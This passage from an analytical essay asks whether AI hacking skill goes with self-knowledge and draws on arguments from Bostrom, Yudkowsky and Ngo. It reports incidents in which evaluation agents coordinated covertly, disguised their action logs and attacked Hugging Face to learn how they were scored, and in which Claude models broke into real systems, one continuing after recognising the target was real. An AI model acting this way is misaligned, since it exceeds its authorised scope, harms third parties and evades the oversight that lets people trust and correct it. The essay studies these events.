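If general ability is the only link, r is zero and the correlation between hacking skill and self-knowledge is 0.24. A model two standard deviations above average in hacking should then be about half a standard deviation above average in self-knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten such models will be below average in self-knowledge.

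But r need not be zero. If the developers who train hardest on security also do the most to teach their models their own limits, r is positive and the correlation could be as high as 0.81. If developers have a fixed budget and must choose between the two, r is negative and the correlation could be as low as −0.33, in which case the models best at hacking would tend to know less about themselves than average.

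If hacking skill and self-knowledge both correlate positively with general ability, they are certain to correlate positively with each other only if the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. If the correlation between hacking skill and general ability is 0.8, the one between self-knowledge and general ability would have to be more than 0.6. A correlation that strong seems unlikely for a model's knowledge of what it can do, which improved with ability in only one of the three model families that Barkan and colleagues tested.

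A correlation among general-purpose models is also not evidence about a system built differently. Mayhem, the program that won DARPA's 2016 hacking contest, cannot process a question about itself, so its win is no reason to expect it to have any self-knowledge.

### When the task itself rewards self-knowledge

A better argument, which doesn't depend on general ability, is that an agent working over many steps may be better at hacking if it knows certain things about itself. Training on hacking would then produce that knowledge directly, which would make X and Y correlate in the equations above.

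Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make this argument about reinforcement learning in general. They expect capable models to get better at identifying which of their knowledge applies to themselves and the context they run in, and at using it to choose actions. They call this situational awareness, a term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It includes knowing how supervisors will react, what interface the model acts through and how people might use other copies of the model. Behavioural tests can detect it, and Ngo and colleagues distinguish it from awareness in the philosophical sense.

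Some researchers expect training to produce self-understanding because it would earn a model more reward on many tasks. A model choosing between plans does better if it knows its own capabilities, because it can judge which plan it is more likely to carry out successfully. Knowing what it knows helps a model answer questions, and knowing how systems like it commonly fail helps it follow requests.

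Suppose an agent practises on test networks that each have two ways in, and it has time to try only one. One way suits its abilities and works 70% of the time, while the other works 20% of the time. An agent that can't tell which is which chooses at random and succeeds 45% of the time. An agent that picks the suitable one four times out of five succeeds 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success would therefore strengthen whatever improved the choice, even though nobody asked the agent to assess itself.

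In a long task, an agent wastes effort if it doesn't know what its permissions allow or how much time it has left. It may also fail if it doesn't know who checks its work and what they count as success.

Even very simple programs can acquire this kind of knowledge. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms, from a 2001 study, that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. They stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. These programs had nothing like general intelligence, but selection favoured those that responded to one fact about their situation.

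The argument gives most reason to expect a system to know its situation and abilities. It gives some reason to expect the system to know how it behaves, because an agent that knows it tends to lose track of long tasks can do better by keeping notes. It gives almost no reason to expect the system to know what it is, since whether it has a body rarely affects which command it should type. It also gives little reason to expect access to internal states, because a hacking agent needs its network to produce the right actions, and being able to report a concept active in the network would seldom help with that.

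Training rewards useful behaviour, which may not require self-knowledge, even of the agent's own situation and abilities. If an agent has the same permissions throughout training, a fixed habit works as well as knowing what they are, but the habit will fail once the permissions change. If the permissions vary, the agent can learn what it needs to know from an error message at the time. Models also don't always learn their limits from practice. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested grew more overconfident during long software tasks.

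### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six tasks at which an AI might excel: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A system that is good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". Bostrom thought it conceivable that a system could have one superpower without the rest, and gave the example of an engineering AI that excelled at technology research but had no skills in other areas. By the same reasoning, a system could have the hacking superpower but be very bad at strategy or persuasion, and it might also know almost nothing about itself.

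Bostrom held this view tentatively. He said it was unclear whether such a limited system was possible in practice, and that creating any one of the superpowers appeared to be as hard as solving the problem of AI in general.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, thinks this kind of separation is unlikely for hard problems. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that the methods easiest for training to find also work on problems we would rather the system couldn't solve, just as a system that learns to drive red cars will be able to drive blue ones. On this view, skill in an open-ended domain would require general methods of investigating and planning, which a system could apply to itself as well as to its target. Yudkowsky also argues that training pushes a system towards accurate beliefs about the world, because false beliefs lead to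 failed predictions.

The example of the cars makes this look easier than it is. Colour makes no difference to driving, but finding a flaw in a server and judging one's own limits have much less in common. Fuzzers also show that at least part of hacking doesn't need general reasoning. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for a long attack on an unfamiliar network, where the system has to work out what each machine is for. But a system that could work out its own limits may never have done so, just as an accountant who is excellent at finding fraud in other people's books may never check their own.

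### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Below, "believed"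 means that agents wrote something in their reasoning and acted on it.

The agents believed many true things about their situation. They worked out that other agents were running in parallel, some on the same task. They tracked their remaining budgets and planned around them. One agent, for example, passed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and more budget left. Many were confident that their task was impossible, and they were often right, since ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents also knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

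But they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, they found a way to work out the secret text that proves success without using the intended flaw. Based on the ExploitGym paper, they believed that a scoring model would read the record of their actions, see how they had got the text and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text.

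This mistake seems to have led the agents to attack another company, Hugging Face, largely to learn about a check that did not exist. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. For 97 of them, the recorded reasons included getting access to the scorer or information about it, and this was the main motive for about 60. Many agents thought that records stored at Hugging Face might show how the scoring worked.

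The agents had trouble discovering the mistake because an agent normally stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it never learned how it had done. Some agents tried to arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after they had finished, but METR reports little success. Other false beliefs did not last as long. For example, one agent confidently predicted when the agents' machines would next restart, and other agents quickly rejected the prediction when the restart did not happen.

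The agents also seem to have had a blind spot about their own reasoning. They worked hard to disguise the record of their actions, but seemed unconcerned that a scorer with the full record could also read their reasoning. METR isn't sure why. One possibility it gives is that the agents learned in RL that scorers ignore written reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train models on it. If so, they had learned the facts about being observed that affected their reward in training, and assumed those facts still held.

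The agent that started the main message board didn't understand its own influence either. It apparently thought that many agents had discovered messaging independently, when its own messages had shown them how.

These hundreds of errors can't be treated as independent, because the agents read one another's messages and a single misreading of the paper could spread to all of them. Their knowledge of other agents may not have come from hacking practice, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

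METR could not question the research model and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The evidence that OpenAI used no such scorer is strong, but the counts of what agents wanted are much less certain.

### Claude models that took real systems for a simulation

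Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of error. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems while trying to retrieve hidden text in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

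The three models involved came to different conclusions about where they were:

| Model | What it took its situation to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A simulation at first, but it eventually recognised in every run that the target was real | Continued each time |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Suspected early on that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
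| An internal research model (one run) | A simulation for most of the run, then a real system | Stopped |

Mythos 5 came closest to recognising that it was on the real internet, but then rejected the idea. It wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. But it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and took this as a sign that they were fake. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged them. The authorities and the date were both genuine. Models learn from text that ends some time before they are released, so today's date can look like a date in the future. If that misled Mythos 5, it had the facts it needed but failed to allow for the age of its own knowledge. Even when real computers began to run a program it had made public, it took them for part of the exercise and never reconsidered.

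Anthropic says the models' belief was arguably reasonable, because the prompt had told them there was no internet access and such tests often include realistic details. This excuses the initial mistake better than what came later. Anthropic itself says a person would probably have realised, from the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to, that this was no longer just a test.

Opus 4.7's behaviour shows that a model can know its situation and still act badly. Anthropic says the model carried on because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs. Similarly, some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, but METR found that such concerns rarely affected what they did.

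The incidents are a poor basis for ranking the three models, because the models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of them account for only one run each. The newest model was the only one to stop. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Ranking the models by hacking skill may also give a different order. Opus 4.7, which recognised its situation in every run, is the model whose hacking ability Anthropic had tried to reduce, while Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the wrong answer.

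Anthropic later found that its first search had missed some runs, and in September its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. METR is also investigating the incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic's research is separate from that investigation.

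The four incidents among 481 million records show that very capable models can be badly wrong about where they are, but not how often. The low count doesn't mean that models almost always judge their situation correctly, because most of those runs gave the model no chance to make this mistake. The search was also for harm, so it would have missed both a model that recognised a real system and stopped at once and one that wrongly took a test for reality.

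### The two views after the incidents

All the agents in these incidents were general-purpose models, so we can't tell from these incidents whether a narrow system could become as skilled at hacking. The incidents are at least consistent with Yudkowsky's view of open-ended domains. Besides looking for software flaws, OpenAI's agents divided up work, argued about who had authority to make changes and persuaded one another to take risks. Bostrom would class much of this as strategy or social manipulation, and the same agents were also skilled at hacking. But developers trained these models on a very wide range of material, so the abilities would have appeared together even if none depended on the others.

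Yudkowsky's point about false beliefs helps to explain the pattern of errors. OpenAI's agents were mostly right about things they could check while they worked, such as the presence of other agents, and wrong about scoring, which they couldn't check. Similarly, Mythos 5 treated a real computer as a simulated one, and its task didn't penalise this mistake because the same actions brought it closer to the hidden text either way. A task therefore seems to reward a system for accurate beliefs about its situation only where a mistake would make the system fail. This explanation is easy to give afterwards, though, and testing it properly would require predicting the errors in advance.

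The incidents also provide very little evidence about three of the five kinds of self-knowledge. Nobody asked these agents to predict their own choices or report their internal states, and they showed knowledge of what they were mainly when they recognised other agents as similar to themselves.

### Three designs compared

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose a way to compare awareness in systems as different as a swarm of firefighting drones and a network that reads medical images. They define awareness by what a system can do with information in pursuit of a goal, and leave consciousness aside. They would give each system a profile with several dimensions rather than rank all systems on one scale, because a system may be strong on one dimension and weak on another.

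The table does this for three hacking systems, using the five kinds of self-knowledge. The small model is a language model fine-tuned for security work, and the frontier agent is one of the strongest general-purpose models, equipped with software tools. "Measured" means that a finding comes from tests of general-purpose models, and "inferred" means that it is a conclusion drawn from a system's design or from tests of similar systems.

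| Kind of self-knowledge | Fuzzer | Small security model | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | None (inferred) | Whatever it kept from earlier training, possibly including a wrong name or maker (inferred) | Better than guessing, with many mistakes (measured) |
| What it can do | None, unless its makers add an estimate (inferred) | Probably overconfident (inferred) | Overconfident, but usually better than chance at telling successes from failures (measured on programming, in models up to 2025) |
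| How it behaves | A record of what it has tried, but no predictions (inferred) | Probably weak, though training could improve it (inferred) | Only modestly better than a simple rule, even in the best model (measured) |
| What internal state it is in | Simple counts, such as time used (inferred) | Unclear, because the type of training matters (inferred) | Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of injected concepts (measured) |
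| What situation it is in | None; it works the same way in a test and in an attack (inferred) | Probably notices obvious cues in the prompt (inferred) | Improves with ability on test questions (measured), but the 2026 incidents included serious errors |

If the fuzzer tracks its running time and stops at a limit, it has accurate information about itself and uses it. Few people would say that it therefore understands itself, so a single piece of self-knowledge can amount to very little. Its developers could also make it estimate its chance of success well without making it more general, much as AlphaFold's developers made it estimate the accuracy of its predictions.

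The answer for the frontier agent may depend on whether we assess one agent or a group. Meertens and colleagues point out that testing single drones can miss what the swarm can do. In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent could learn from the message board within minutes what others had taken hours to find out about their shared situation, and it could adopt their mistakes just as quickly.

The entries for the small security model are the least certain, because security training could make a small model's self-knowledge better or worse. If the model learns by copying a much stronger model's worked solutions, it may also copy that model's confidence without gaining all of its abilities. RL on its own attempts would expose it to its own failures, but it would have an incentive to learn its limits from them only if its tasks let it choose what to attempt.
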